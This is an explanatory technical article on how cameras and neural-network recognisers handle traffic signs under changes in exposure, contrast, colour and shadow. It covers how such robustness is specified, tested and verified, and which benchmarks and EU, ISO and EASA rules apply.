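# Testing and verifying image recognition under changes in lighting and contrast

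## How a camera and a neural network read a traffic sign

Traffic sign recognition is the automatic reading of road signs from camera images. Driver-assistance systems use it to remind drivers of a speed limit or warn them of a stop sign, and self-driving cars need it to obey traffic rules. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* that recognition relies mainly on cameras because signs are small and their meaning lies in colours and fine symbols. Laser scanners and radar usually add only supporting evidence.

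Low sun, a tunnel entrance or a badly chosen shutter time can change every pixel in the image of a stop sign that a person would still read at a glance. The recogniser, the software that finds a sign in an image and names it, receives only the changed pixels. Some failures begin in the camera and no software can repair them, so anyone judging the recogniser's reliability needs to know both how the camera turns light into numbers and how the neural network turns those numbers into a label.

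### From the sign to the sensor

The white letters of a stop sign reflect light of all colours. The red background reflects red light and absorbs most of the green and blue, so the letters stand out mainly in green and blue. A lens gathers this light and focuses it on the sensor. *Neural Field Representations of Mobile Computational Photography* (Chugunov, 2025) describes how the sensor records it. Each photodiode, a light-sensitive cell on the sensor, turns photons into electric charge. Electronics amplify the charge, and a converter turns it into a whole number. Photodiodes cannot tell colours apart, so manufacturers lay a red, green or blue filter over each one, and each pixel initially measures only one colour.

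Exposure is how much light the sensor collects and how much the camera amplifies the signal. The aperture (the width of the lens opening) and the shutter time control the light, and the gain controls the amplification. Photographers measure exposure in stops, where one stop is a doubling or a halving. Chugunov shows that every way of brightening an image has a drawback: a wider aperture blurs anything out of focus, a longer shutter time smears anything moving across the frame, and a higher gain amplifies the noise along with the signal.

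In *JOCA*, a study of driving cameras, Yan, Bryson and Dansereau (2025) give a pixel's intensity as I = E × G × φ, where E is the shutter time, G the gain and φ the light arriving at the pixel. Doubling the shutter time doubles the intensity, up to the image's maximum level. In an 8-bit image, levels run from 0 to 255, and the camera records anything brighter as 255. Yan and colleagues train control software that uses each frame to choose the exposure for the next. With this kind of controller, the camera can take the first image after a tunnel with settings chosen for the dark.

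### Too much light and too little

Clipping is the loss of detail when a pixel reaches its highest or lowest possible value. For example, the green channel of a stop sign might measure 0.4 in the letters and 0.1 in the background, in linear light (a scale proportional to the amount of light) with a maximum of 1.

| Extra exposure | Letters | Background | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
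| 1 stop | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 stops | 1.0 (would be 1.6) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 stops | 1.0 (would be 3.2) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 4 stops | 1.0 (would be 6.4) | 1.0 (would be 1.6) | 0 |

The first extra stop makes the letters easier to see. From the second stop on, the letters stay at the maximum value while the background gets brighter. At four stops the two values are equal, and the letters vanish from the channel. Software cannot restore them from that channel, because it has no recorded difference to work from. The letters would remain in the blue channel if the background there originally measured less than 0.0625. Four stops multiply the value by 16, so the background would still be below the maximum of 1. A program could also guess the word from the sign's octagonal outline without reading the letters.

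Underexposure leaves the letters four times as bright as the background, however dark the image gets, because halving the light halves both values. But the noise grows relative to the signal. Photons arrive at random, which produces an error of about the square root of their number (shot noise), and the electronics add an error of their own (read noise). Suppose a pixel holds at most 10,000 electrons and has a read noise of 5 electrons. At the starting exposure, the letters produce 4,000 electrons and the background 1,000, and the difference between one letter pixel and one background pixel is about 42 times its random error. This ratio falls to about 10 at four stops darker, about 4 at six stops and only 1.4 at eight stops. At eight stops, a plain 8-bit linear scale also rounds both letters and background to 0, which removes the remaining difference.

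Darkness obscures detail gradually, and some of it can be recovered. Averaging several frames of a still scene reduces noise in proportion to the square root of the number of frames, according to *Mobile Computational Photography* (2021), a tutorial on camera processing. Averaging can't recover detail from a clipped pixel, because its value is 1.0 in every frame.

A camera's dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest light it can record without clipping and the faintest it can distinguish from noise. According to *Neural Block-wise Auto-exposure for Single-Shot High Dynamic Range Imaging* (2026), real scenes can span 100,000,000 to 1, while an 8-bit image spans 256 to 1. The sensors in car cameras capture a much wider range than an 8-bit image. Perks, Hung and colleagues, engineers at the chipmaker onsemi, describe an automotive sensor family that reaches 110 decibels in a single exposure,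 roughly 300,000 to 1 or 18 stops, and up to 150 decibels with a second exposure. Such a sensor could record the stop sign in the table with many stops to spare, but whether the recogniser benefits depends on how the sensor's output is processed.

### Colour and tone processing

An image signal processor, a chip that turns raw measurements into an ordinary picture, usually sits between the sensor and the recogniser. It subtracts the small signal that the sensor produces in complete darkness, corrects defective pixels and fills in the two missing colours at each pixel from its neighbours. It then applies white balance, colour conversion and tone mapping, and reduces noise at some stage. The order of these steps varies, and *Mobile Computational Photography* notes that many of the routines are proprietary and that two manufacturers can tune the same chip to give different pictures. A test result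 is therefore specific to the camera and settings used.

White balance compensates for the colour of the light. The processor estimates how strong the light is in red, green and blue and divides each channel by its estimate. The estimate is partly a guess, because the light that reaches the camera is the product of the illumination and the surface colour, and many combinations of the two give the same product. In Chugunov's example, a photograph of a pink flower in white light could equally show a white flower in magenta light. A wrong estimate shifts the red of a stop sign towards another hue. White balance cannot restore clipped letters, because values that are equal before the division are still equal after it.

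Tone mapping compresses the 10 to 14 bits of the raw measurement into the 8 to 10 bits of the finished image, and it can also lose detail. *WildRelight* (2026) compares a high-dynamic-range image built from raw files with an ordinary 8-bit one. Where both look plain white on a screen, the raw-based image still holds faint gradations in the clouds. The last part of tone mapping is gamma encoding, a curve that gives more of the available levels to dark tones. *NeRF in the Dark* (2021) gives the standard version, which maps a linear value z to 12.92z if z is at most 0.0031308, and otherwise to 1.055 × z^(1/2.4) − 0.055.

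The curve turns the stop sign's linear values of 0.4 for the letters and 0.1 for the background into 170 and 89 on the 8-bit scale. One more stop of exposure doubles the light and raises these values to 231 and 124. Both increases are less than 40%, and they differ in size, with the letters gaining 61 and the background 35. Adding a constant to every pixel of a finished image therefore only roughly approximates a change of exposure, which matters when engineers write lighting changes as formulas.

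These steps affect recognition as well as appearance. *FreqAdapt* (2026), a study of object detection from raw images, removed its system's processing steps one at a time and tested each version on dark photographs. The full system's detection score was 27.2 out of 100. It fell by 2.0 points without gamma and by only 0.2 without white balance. The photographs were of general objects, and colour may well matter more for signs, where it carries part of the meaning.

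### From pixels to a label

Most recognisers work in two stages, detection and classification, which *Robust Traffic Sign Recognition Against Camera Failures* (Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues, 2022) treats as separate tasks. The detector searches the whole image and draws a box around each sign. The classifier takes the contents of each box, scaled to a fixed size, and identifies the sign. Bad light can cause errors in either stage, and a sign that the detector misses never reaches the classifier.

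Today both stages are usually neural networks. A neural network classifier is a function that takes pixel values as input and returns one score for each class of sign. For a colour image of 48 × 48 pixels and 43 classes, it takes 6,912 numbers and returns 43, and the class with the highest score is the answer. The function is made of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which replaces negative inputs with zero and leaves other inputs unchanged. Training adjusts the weights and constants until the scores fit the labels of many example images.

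A single unit is enough to show how exposure affects recognition. Its inputs are one letter pixel and one background pixel of the stop sign, in linear light, and it computes ReLU(letter − background − 0.25). It responds when a bright patch lies next to a dark one. For the rows of the table, its outputs are 0.05, 0.35, 0.35, 0 and 0. At four stops, the letters are no longer in the image. At three stops, they are still 0.2 brighter than their surroundings, but the output is 0 because the difference is below the unit's threshold of 0.25. A recogniser can therefore fail on an image that a person can still read.

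### Accuracy, and the light a test set leaves out

Accuracy is the share of images that a classifier labels correctly. For a single kind of sign, precision and recall are more informative. For stop signs, precision is the share of "stop" answers that are right, and recall is the share of actual stop signs that get the answer "stop". Suppose 20 out of 1,000 images show a stop sign, and a recogniser answers "stop" 18 times, 15 of them correctly. Its precision is 15/18, or 83%, and its recall is 15/20, or 75%. Its accuracy in deciding between "stop" and "not stop" is 99.2%, because it made only 8 mistakes, even though it missed a quarter of the stop signs.

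Real results show the same gap. In *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning*, Mishra and Lone (2025) tested classifiers on signs photographed at night in India. One of them, YOLO-TS, labelled 89.7% of the images correctly, but its recall was 74.4% when averaged over the classes, with rare signs counting as much as common ones.

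The best-known test in this field is the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues describe in *Man vs. Computer*. They made it from about 10 hours of video recorded on German roads. Its 51,840 images, in 43 classes, are cropped around the sign, so it tests classification and not detection. The images show just over 1,700 physical signs, with 30 images of each taken as the car approached. All images of one physical sign went into the same part of the data, so no classifier was tested on a sign used to train it. The best system in the 2011 competition, a committee of neural networks, classified 99.46% of the 12,630 test images correctly, compared with 99.22% for the best human.

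That leaves about 68 errors, and more than 15% of them came from a single sign, a yellow diamond that marks a priority road. The committee failed on about half of the images of this sign, the ones so overexposed that most of the yellow centre was gone. People rarely have trouble with this sign because its shape is unique.

Stallkamp and colleagues filmed only in daytime, in March, October and November 2010, with one camera model under automatic exposure. A score on such a set estimates how often the classifier is right on similar images. It doesn't estimate accuracy at night, with a different camera or with faulty exposure control, because the test contains no such images and training did not constrain the classifier's scores on them. The 12,630 test images are also somewhat weaker evidence than the same number of independent images would be, because they show 421 physical signs, with 30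 images of each taken on a single drive past. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) divides part of GTSRB into dark and bright images and describes the dark ones as taken at night, although all were filmed in daytime. Its experiment is still informative, since ordinary classifiers got about half of the test images right on this split, with only the ten largest classes.

In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) introduce a benchmark of over a million sign images and warn that high accuracy on a benchmark need not carry over to real roads. When Mishra and Lone trained recognisers on Indian daytime images alone and tested them on night images, the detection score fell to about 5 out of 100. It rose above 90 once they added an equal number of night images to the training data. The day and night images came from different collections,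 so light was probably not the only thing that changed.

A system from the chipmaker Qualcomm, which follows each sign over many frames, missed fewer signs at night (0.17%) than by day (0.67%) on data from more than 60 countries. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) says one likely reason is that cars drive more slowly at night, which gives the system more frames of each sign. The paper adds that the night figure may be too low, because human checkers have trouble spotting distant signs in the dark.

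### Testing and verification

Testing means trying particular inputs and checking the answers. Verification here means supporting a claim about inputs that nobody has tried, either with a mathematical proof that covers every input in a stated set or with a statistical argument that holds with a stated confidence. Engineers often use the word more broadly, for any check against a requirement, including tests.

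The single ReLU unit from above is small enough to show the difference between testing and verification. Tests at 0, 1, 2 and 3 extra stops show that it responds at the first three exposures but not at the last. They don't cover exposures in between, such as 1.5 or 2.8 stops. Let t be the factor by which the exposure grows. As long as nothing clips, up to t = 2.5, the sum inside the ReLU is 0.4t − 0.1t − 0.25, or 0.3t − 0.25. This rises with t and is already positive at t = 1, so the unit responds at every exposure from 1 to 2.5. Beyond that, the letters stay at 1.0 and the sum becomes 0.75 − 0.1t, which remains positive until t reaches 7.5, about 2.9 stops up. The algebra therefore covers every exposure between the tested ones and locates the point of failure, which the tests had only placed somewhere between 2 and 3 stops. The result holds only for this one unit and for an exposure model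 without noise or gamma encoding. A real recogniser has many units, each of which can switch on or off as the light changes.

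## Stating which lighting changes the system must withstand

Algebra could settle the claim about the single ReLU unit because the claim specified how exposure changes the pixels, how far the exposure may rise and what the unit had to do. "Works in any light" specifies none of these, so anyone who wants to test or prove it has to replace it with narrower statements. One example is that the system still answers "stop" for a given photograph of a stop sign after any amount from −0.1 to 0.1 is added to every pixel value.

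### Local and global robustness

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, give such statements a general form, which they use in a checking tool called VeriVis. Let f be the recogniser and x an image. A transformation T(x; c) alters the image, and the lighting parameter c, taken from a permitted set C, fixes by how much. A property P separates acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones. Then:

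- f is locally robust at x if P(f(T(x; c))) holds for every c in C;
- f is globally robust if it is locally robust at every x in X, the set of inputs.

Pei and colleagues use "safe" for what most later work calls "robust". For a sign classifier, P usually requires the same answer as for the unaltered image. A looser version allows any of the k highest-scoring answers for the original. For a network that steers a car, P can require the steering angle to stay within a tolerance t of the original angle. P could also allow the network to refuse to answer, if the rest of the car can handle a refusal.

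A classifier can be locally robust at an image and still be wrong about it, for example if it reads a stop sign as "yield" at every brightness. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by checking only the 1,145 of 1,342 test images (85.3%) that its classifier, an Airbus prototype, labelled correctly to begin with. Any percentage of robust images in its results is therefore a percentage of those 1,145 images.

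For global robustness, the set X must be chosen carefully. Suppose X contains every possible array of pixel values, and C allows brightness shifts of up to 0.1, with clipping at 1. Brightening an image of a stop sign by 0.1 ten times raises every pixel to 1, which leaves a plain white image. Each image along the way also belongs to X, so the answer must not change at any step, and the white image must get the answer "stop". By the same argument, starting from a 50 km/h sign, the white image must get the answer "50". Any image can be brightened to white in this way, so only a recogniser that gives every image the same answer can meet the requirement.

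So X has to be limited to images that the system could receive and in which the sign is still readable. Nobody can list those images or describe them with a formula. Pei and colleagues call global safety much more challenging than local safety, and they verify only local safety, one image at a time.

### Brightness, contrast, exposure, gamma and shadow

What a result means depends on the choice of T, and two formulas with the same name can describe different changes in lighting. The table applies five changes to the green channel of the stop sign from the previous section. In the finished image, the green values are 0.67 for the letters and 0.35 for the background, on a scale from 0 to 1. Results outside this scale are clipped to 0 or 1, and the differences are calculated from unrounded values.

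| Change | New value of a pixel x | Letters | Background | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | x | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| brightness shift, b = 0.2 | x + b | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| contrast change, m = 0.5, c = 0.5 | m + c(x − m) | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| exposure, s = 1 stop | decode x to linear light, multiply by 2^s, encode again | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| gamma, g = 0.5 | x^g | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
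| shadow, k = 0.2, shaded part | decode x to linear light, multiply by k, encode again | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

A **brightness shift** is the simplest way to imitate a brighter or darker scene. It raises the letters and the background by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same until pixel values clip. The two physical changes it might imitate both alter that difference. Extra exposure widens it by raising the letters more than the background. Stray sunlight scattered by a dirty windscreen narrows it, because the sunlight adds a roughly constant amount of light and gamma encoding turns an equal addition of light into a larger step for dark pixels. If the stray light adds 0.1 in linear light, the pixel values of the letters rise by 0.07 and those of the background by 0.14.

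The formula has to include clipping. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, limit the result to the interval from 0 to 1. The brightness formula of Elboher and colleagues has no such limit. Their largest shift, 0.5, turns a pixel value of 0.7 into 1.2, which no camera produces, and two pixels that a camera would both record as 1 keep different values.

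The effect of a **contrast change** depends heavily on the fixed value m. Pei and colleagues multiply the pixel values directly, so m = 0. Elboher and colleagues use a mean pixel value of 0.2585. *DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021), a study of German speed-limit signs, uses a formula equivalent to m = 0.5. With c = 1.5, the stop sign's letters and background become 1.00 and 0.52 for m = 0, 0.87 and 0.39 for m = 0.2585, and 0.75 and 0.27 for m = 0.5. The background gets brighter in the first two cases and darker in the third, so a statement like "robust to a 50% contrast change" means little without the value of m.

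In *DeepCert*, c is never below 1, so the contrast formula only makes bright parts brighter and dark parts darker. *DeepCert* models washed-out images with its haze formula, (1 − ε)x + εC, where C is the colour of the haze and ε its density. This is also a contrast change, with m = C and c = 1 − ε. The formula assumes uniform haze across the image. On a real road, haze obscures distant objects more, so the trees behind a sign fade more than the sign.

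A single formula can often replace the table's calculation for exposure. If the camera used the standard gamma curve, an exposure change of s stops turns a pixel x into −0.055 + 2^(s/2.4) × (x + 0.055), clipped at 1, as long as the value stays above about level 10 of 255. This is a contrast change around −0.055, just below black. Of the published formulas, the one that Pei and colleagues call contrast, with m = 0, therefore comes closest to an exposure change.

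The simulation still differs from a real change of camera settings. It scales the noise without changing its pattern, and it doesn't add the motion blur that a longer shutter time can cause. It also can't restore detail that clipping removed from the original photograph. Engineers can avoid part of the problem by starting from raw sensor data, but they then have to reproduce the camera's own tone mapping, which may differ from the standard curve.

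A **gamma change** imitates a different tone curve, for example after a supplier retunes the image processor. It leaves pixel values of 0 and 1 fixed and shifts the values between them without clipping any. A recogniser that withstands a wide range of g may therefore still fail on an overexposed sign, where clipping does occur.

Describing a **cast shadow** requires its strength and a map of where it falls. In linear light, each shaded pixel keeps a fraction k of its value and the others stay unchanged. At k = 0.2, the shaded letters (0.31) are darker than the sunlit background (0.35), so no single brightness threshold separates letters from background across the whole sign. People can read a sign shaded this way without much effort.

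The map is the hard part to specify, because a branch, a lamp post and a passing lorry cast shadows with different outlines and soft or sharp edges. The blue sky still lights the shaded part, so k should be larger for blue than for red. Pei and colleagues note that lighting with varying shadows produces a far larger set of images than a simple transformation does, and that engineers may only be able to check such sets probabilistically.

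None of these formulas turns a daytime photograph into a night one. Traffic signs are retroreflective, meaning they send headlamp light back towards the car, while the scenery around them stays dark. Imitating this effect requires a model of the scene or photographs taken at night.

### Hue and saturation

Colour changes must be computed from all three channels together. Mohapatra and colleagues convert each pixel to hue, saturation and lightness. Hue is a position on a colour wheel, with red at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°. Lightness l is the average of the largest and smallest channel values, and saturation s measures how far the colour is from grey. A hue change adds an angle to every pixel's hue. A saturation change replaces s with s′ = s + ε, kept between 0 and 1, and changes each channel value R to l + (R − l) × s′/s.

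A red background with channel values (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) has a lightness of 0.5 and a saturation of 0.6. Rotating the hue by 30° gives (0.8, 0.5, 0.2), an orange. Halving the saturation instead gives (0.65, 0.35, 0.35), a dull red that could also result from faded paint or a less vivid camera setting. At zero saturation, all three values are 0.5.

The hue formula does not correctly model how coloured light or a white balance error affects white letters. White has no saturation, so turning the hue leaves the letters unchanged, whereas yellow light would tint them. A better model multiplies each channel in linear light by its own factor. If the blue channel drops to half, white letters at (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) become (0.9, 0.9, 0.45), a clear yellow. A recogniser that relies on finding white next to red could therefore pass every hue test and still fail under a sodium street lamp.

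### Why limits on small noise miss lighting

Most research on robustness instead requires that the answer stay the same for every altered image within a small distance of the original. This distance is usually either the largest change to any single value or the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The changes may form any pattern, because the requirement came from work on attackers who design noise to fool a network.

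A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Adding 0.1 to each value is a change of Euclidean length 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5, and a person barely notices it. Turning ten black pixels white has almost the same length, because it changes 30 values by 1 each and √30 is about 5.5. On a sign this small, ten pixels may well be enough to close the gaps in a 3 and make it an 8. A Euclidean limit wide enough to include the mild brightness shift therefore also includes images of a different sign, for which the system should give a different answer.

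Measuring the largest change to any one value avoids that comparison, but a limit of 0.1 that covers the brightness shift also covers every pattern in which each value moves up or down by as much as 0.1. Networks usually fail on some such pattern at limits far below 0.1. In *DeepCert*, Paterson and colleagues computed the smallest disturbance that changed the answer of two small speed-sign classifiers, for arbitrary noise and for haze. In the selected results they print, arbitrary noise of 0.002 to 0.010 was enough, while haze had to reach a density of 0.225 to 0.830.

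Noise results don't reliably rank classifiers in the same order as lighting results. On one image in *DeepCert*, the first classifier failed at a noise level of 0.002 and the second at 0.006, but the first withstood haze up to 0.623 and the second only up to 0.525. On another image, both failed at a noise level of 0.002, but the first withstood twice as much haze. These are only two images, and the classifiers were weak (82% and 85% accurate), but one reversal is enough to show that the noise figure can't replace the haze figure.

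Requirements written in terms of the lighting parameter avoid the problem because the permitted images form a line, or a surface if there are two parameters, instead of a ball in 3,072 dimensions. Using the same underlying proof methods for both approaches, Mohapatra and colleagues certified ranges roughly 100 to 1,000 times as large when they worked directly with the lighting parameter as when they first converted the lighting change into a noise limit.

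### Choosing the ranges

A formula does not specify how far the light may change, and published ranges often have no stated connection to roads or cameras. Elboher and colleagues tested brightness shifts up to 0.5 in either direction and contrast factors from 0.1 to 1.9. Applied to the stop sign with their value of m, a contrast factor of 0.1 leaves the letters at 0.30 and the background at 0.27, a gap of about 8 levels out of 255. They describe the number of possible operating conditions as effectively infinite and report how robustness falls as the range grows, instead of setting one range that the system must withstand. That is sensible for a research prototype, but a requirement needs a stated limit.

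*DeepCert* shows what happens when no upper limit is set on the change. Paterson and colleagues raised the haze density to 1, where every image is a single flat colour. Their two best classifiers assigned that colour to one particular speed limit, so signs with this limit appeared almost immune to haze, even though the classifiers were labelling images with no readable sign in them.

One way to find an endpoint is to measure the exposure error that remains after the camera adjusts to the light on the roads where the system will drive. This error is how far the sign's brightness in the image lies from its usual level when the car leaves a tunnel or faces a low sun. Direct sunlight gives around 100,000 lux and a lit street at night perhaps 10, a ratio of 10,000 to 1, or about 13 stops. Automatic exposure removes most of that variation before the image exists, so requiring the recogniser to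 withstand all 13 stops would be a mistake. Engineers can log the remaining error on test drives, but the log will contain little data on the conditions that matter most, because dazzling moments are short and rare.

The camera also limits the range of lighting changes a system can be required to withstand. In the example from the previous section, the green background clips once the exposure rises tenfold, or by 3.3 stops, and the letters vanish from that channel. Requiring a recogniser to read them there at higher exposures would be pointless. As exposure falls, noise grows gradually relative to the signal, so engineers have to decide how much of it to accept. Both limits depend on how bright the original image is. A photograph that starts one stop brighter clips after 2.3 stops, so a requirement of "up to 3 stops" that is achievable for the first image would be impossible for this one.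 Stating the range in terms of the result, such as the remaining difference between letters and background, applies the same standard to every image.

The most natural limit is the point where people begin to misread the signs, since the original complaint was that a machine fails on signs a person can still read. To find it, experimenters would show people increasingly altered copies of each sign and record when the mistakes begin. This limit depends on how long people look, on the size of the picture and on the screen, which cannot reproduce the glare of a real sun. It also differs between signs, because people can recognise a stop sign by its octagon long after the word becomes unreadable, but they need to read the digits on a speed limit sign. Matching people may be too low a standard for a car that drives itself, or too high for one that only reminds the driver.

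In practice, it works best to treat the camera limit and the legibility limit as outer bounds, and to use measured conditions to set how much of the range between them the system must cover. Beyond those bounds, the system should be required to detect that the sign is unreadable rather than read it.

Ranges for several parameters also need to be considered together, because a recogniser that passes each range separately may still fail on a combination. Multiplying the stop sign's pixel values by 1.5 widens the difference between letters and background from 0.32 to 0.47, and adding 0.3 to the original values leaves it at 0.32. Multiplying and then adding clips the letters at 1 and raises the background to 0.82, which reduces the difference to 0.18.

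### The specification problem

A verifier checks ordinary software against a specification. A sorting routine, for example, is correct if its output is in order and contains the same items as its input. No comparable formula defines "stop sign" in terms of pixels. If one existed, engineers could use it as the recogniser and would not need a neural network. Pei and colleagues make the same point about driving, where a complete specification would amount to rebuilding the logic of a human driver, and conclude that verification should check partial properties of inputs and outputs.

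Local robustness is such a partial property, and it avoids the need for the missing definition by using the label of the original image. If a person labelled a photograph as a stop sign, the proof shows that the altered copies get the same label. It does not show that the label was right, or that a copy at the far end of the range still looks like a stop sign to a person. It also does not cover stop signs outside the test set.

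Suppose an engineer wants to conclude that a car will read a particular sign at dusk, given a daytime photograph and a proof of local robustness. A person has to judge that the daytime label is correct. Measurements have to show that the dusk image equals T(x; c) for some c in the range, which is never exactly true with real noise and optics. The proof supplies only the remaining step, that the network gives both images the same label. Elboher and colleagues partly address the measurement problem by verifying brightness shifts and arbitrary noise together, so that the dusk image only has to be close to a brightness-shifted copy. However, allowing for noise brings back the patterns on which networks fail most easily, and their classifier was much more sensitive to noise than to brightness or contrast.

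A failure of local robustness is easier to interpret than a proof of it. If the recogniser labels a slightly darker copy of a stop sign "priority road", and a person can still read the sign, we know the recogniser is wrong without needing a full definition of a stop sign. Testing local robustness is therefore a good way to find faults, even for someone who doubts that proving it shows much about real roads.

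### What rules and standards require

The most specific legal requirements concern speed limits. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), amended in 2023, covers intelligent speed assistance, which shows the driver the current limit and either warns about speeding or holds the car back. It does not cover stop signs. The system must work in all illumination conditions, day or night, "without direct blinding sunlight" and with dipped headlamps where appropriate. The sign must be undamaged, uncovered and visible for at least one second, in weather that does not affect its visibility. The regulation gives no measured light levels for these conditions.

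Approval involves two kinds of test for reading the limit:

- **Individual signs.** The car passes at least three different signs with a numerical limit, including one on an electronic display, and must show each limit correctly no later than 2 seconds after passing the sign. The signs' positions must not be in the car's map data. A similar test covers signs without a number, such as the end of a limit.
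- **A road drive.** Over 400 km, with at least 15% of the distance in darkness, the system must have the correct limit for 90% of the total distance and for 80% on each of three road types. The drive can end after 300 km if the score has settled.

These figures are weaker evidence about lighting than they may appear. If its errors were independent, a system that reads each sign correctly 80% of the time would pass a three-sign test about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). The road drive must include at least 60 km in darkness, and the system may be wrong for up to 40 km. It could therefore be wrong for two thirds of the dark distance and still pass, if it made almost no mistakes by day and its errors were spread over the road types. The system may also use map data during the drive, so a correct limit on the display doesn't show that the camera read anything.

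The rules make two exceptions for low sun. The recognition requirement does not apply in direct blinding sunlight, and the European Commission does not require temporary sun glare to trigger the failure warning.

The international standards for road vehicles are more general. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when no part has failed, such as a camera being dazzled by the sun. Manufacturers following it search for the conditions that trigger these hazards and set their own acceptance criteria. ISO/PAS 8800 extends safety engineering to AI components, including their requirements and data. Neither standard sets a universal lighting range or recognition rate, so manufacturers must choose and justify their own.

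Aviation is moving towards a similar arrangement. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) names robustness as one of the main challenges and says that the paper's objectives are not yet definitive guidance. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that, under these objectives, developers must define the operating conditions in which the machine-learning component has to perform as expected, and that this definition also guides the choice of training and test data. In a 2026 summary of its approach, EASA asks for evidence that a system works safely and reliably within these declared conditions, including evidence from robustness testing.

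Binding rules are still some way off. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025, closed the public comment period in March 2026, and had not responded to the comments by September. Elboher and colleagues report that EASA expects formal verification to become a likely means of compliance, while noting that current methods handle only limited network sizes and properties.

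## Measuring recognition under simulated exposure, contrast and colour changes

Once a requirement specifies a formula and a range, engineers need only labelled images to start testing. They apply one lighting change at increasing strength, run the recogniser on every copy and plot its score against the strength. The original labels remain valid as long as a person could still read the altered sign.

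### Three ways to score the same test

The same set of answers can produce very different scores. Suppose a recogniser reads four images at five levels of brightening:

| Image | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | right | right |
| B | right | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| C | right | wrong | right | right | right |
| D | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |

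Accuracy at level 5 is 50%, because two of the four answers there are right. The robustness score, which is the share of images that the recogniser reads correctly at every level, is 25%, because only image A qualifies. The average first failure is the mean of the lowest strengths at which the images fail. B first fails at 80% of the maximum strength, C at 40% and D at 60%, while A, which never fails, counts as 100%, so the average is 70%. C's failure lowers the robustness score and the average first failure but does not affect accuracy at level 5, because the recogniser reads C correctly again at that level.

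If a system must answer correctly at every brightness in a range, the robustness score is the relevant measure. It is still an upper limit, because the system may fail at brightness levels between those tested.

In *Impact of Light and Shadow on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2023) measured accuracy at unusually closely spaced brightness levels. They took 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 kinds of object, and multiplied the pixel values by 24 factors from 0.5 to 2.9, clipping the results at 255. This produced 1.2 million altered images. Multiplying the pixel values is a contrast change with m = 0, which is close to an exposure change, so doubling them corresponds to about 2.4 stops. The table gives the percentage accuracy of four of their six networks.

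| Factor | Approximate stops | ResNet50 | VGG19 | GoogleNet | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.4 | 80.0 | 76.1 | 72.2 | 58.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 85.8 | 82.5 | 75.9 | 71.6 |
| 2 | +2.4 | 71.6 | 65.6 | 66.5 | 48.6 |
| 2.9 | +3.7 | 53.9 | 45.4 | 53.0 | 28.5 |

Halving and doubling pixel values are equally large changes in stops, but ResNet50 lost 5.8 points on the darker images and 14.1 on the brighter ones. The difference is probably due to clipping, because doubling sets every value above 127 to the maximum, while halving only merges neighbouring levels.

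The ranking of the networks also changed. VGG19 was 6.7 points more accurate than GoogleNet on unaltered images but 7.6 points less accurate at the strongest brightening. Choosing between them by their accuracy on unaltered images would therefore have meant using the worse network for overexposed images.

The starting scores look too high. AlexNet usually gets about 57% of ImageNet's standard validation photographs right, so a starting score of 71.6% suggests that the sample included photographs from the networks' training data. The drops in accuracy are probably more trustworthy than the scores themselves.

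### CURE-TSD-Real, a test on altered road videos

In *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions*, Temel, Chen and AlRegib (2019) built a test of this kind for traffic signs. Their dataset, CURE-TSD-Real, starts from 49 videos of 300 frames each, filmed on Belgian roads, with 14 types of sign. They used the video editor Adobe After Effects to alter every video in 12 ways, at five levels each: overexposure, darkening, colour removal, shadow, haze, noise, two kinds of blur, rain, snow, a dirty lens and faulty video encoding. With the originals, this makes 2,989 videos and almost 900,000 frames.

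The study tested the two best systems from a 2017 competition on 15 of the scenes and their altered copies. The other 34 scenes, with the same alterations, formed the training set. A detection counted as correct only if the overlap between its box and the true box was at least half of the area that the two boxes covered together. Both systems used one neural network to find signs and another to classify them. The first system also had a network that predicted which alteration a frame had undergone, and it used that prediction to select a correction.

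| Condition | First system: precision | First system: recall | Second system: precision | Second system: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| overexposure | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| darkening | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| colour removal | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| shadow | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| haze | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.07 |

Overexposure was the only one of these changes that severely impaired both systems, and the filter settings partly explain why. The five levels raise the exposure setting in After Effects by 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 stops. In the earlier stop sign example, the letters vanish from the green channel after 3.3 stops. From level 3 (5 stops) upwards, much of a typical sign's detail is therefore gone, so part of the measured loss would have been unavoidable for any recogniser.

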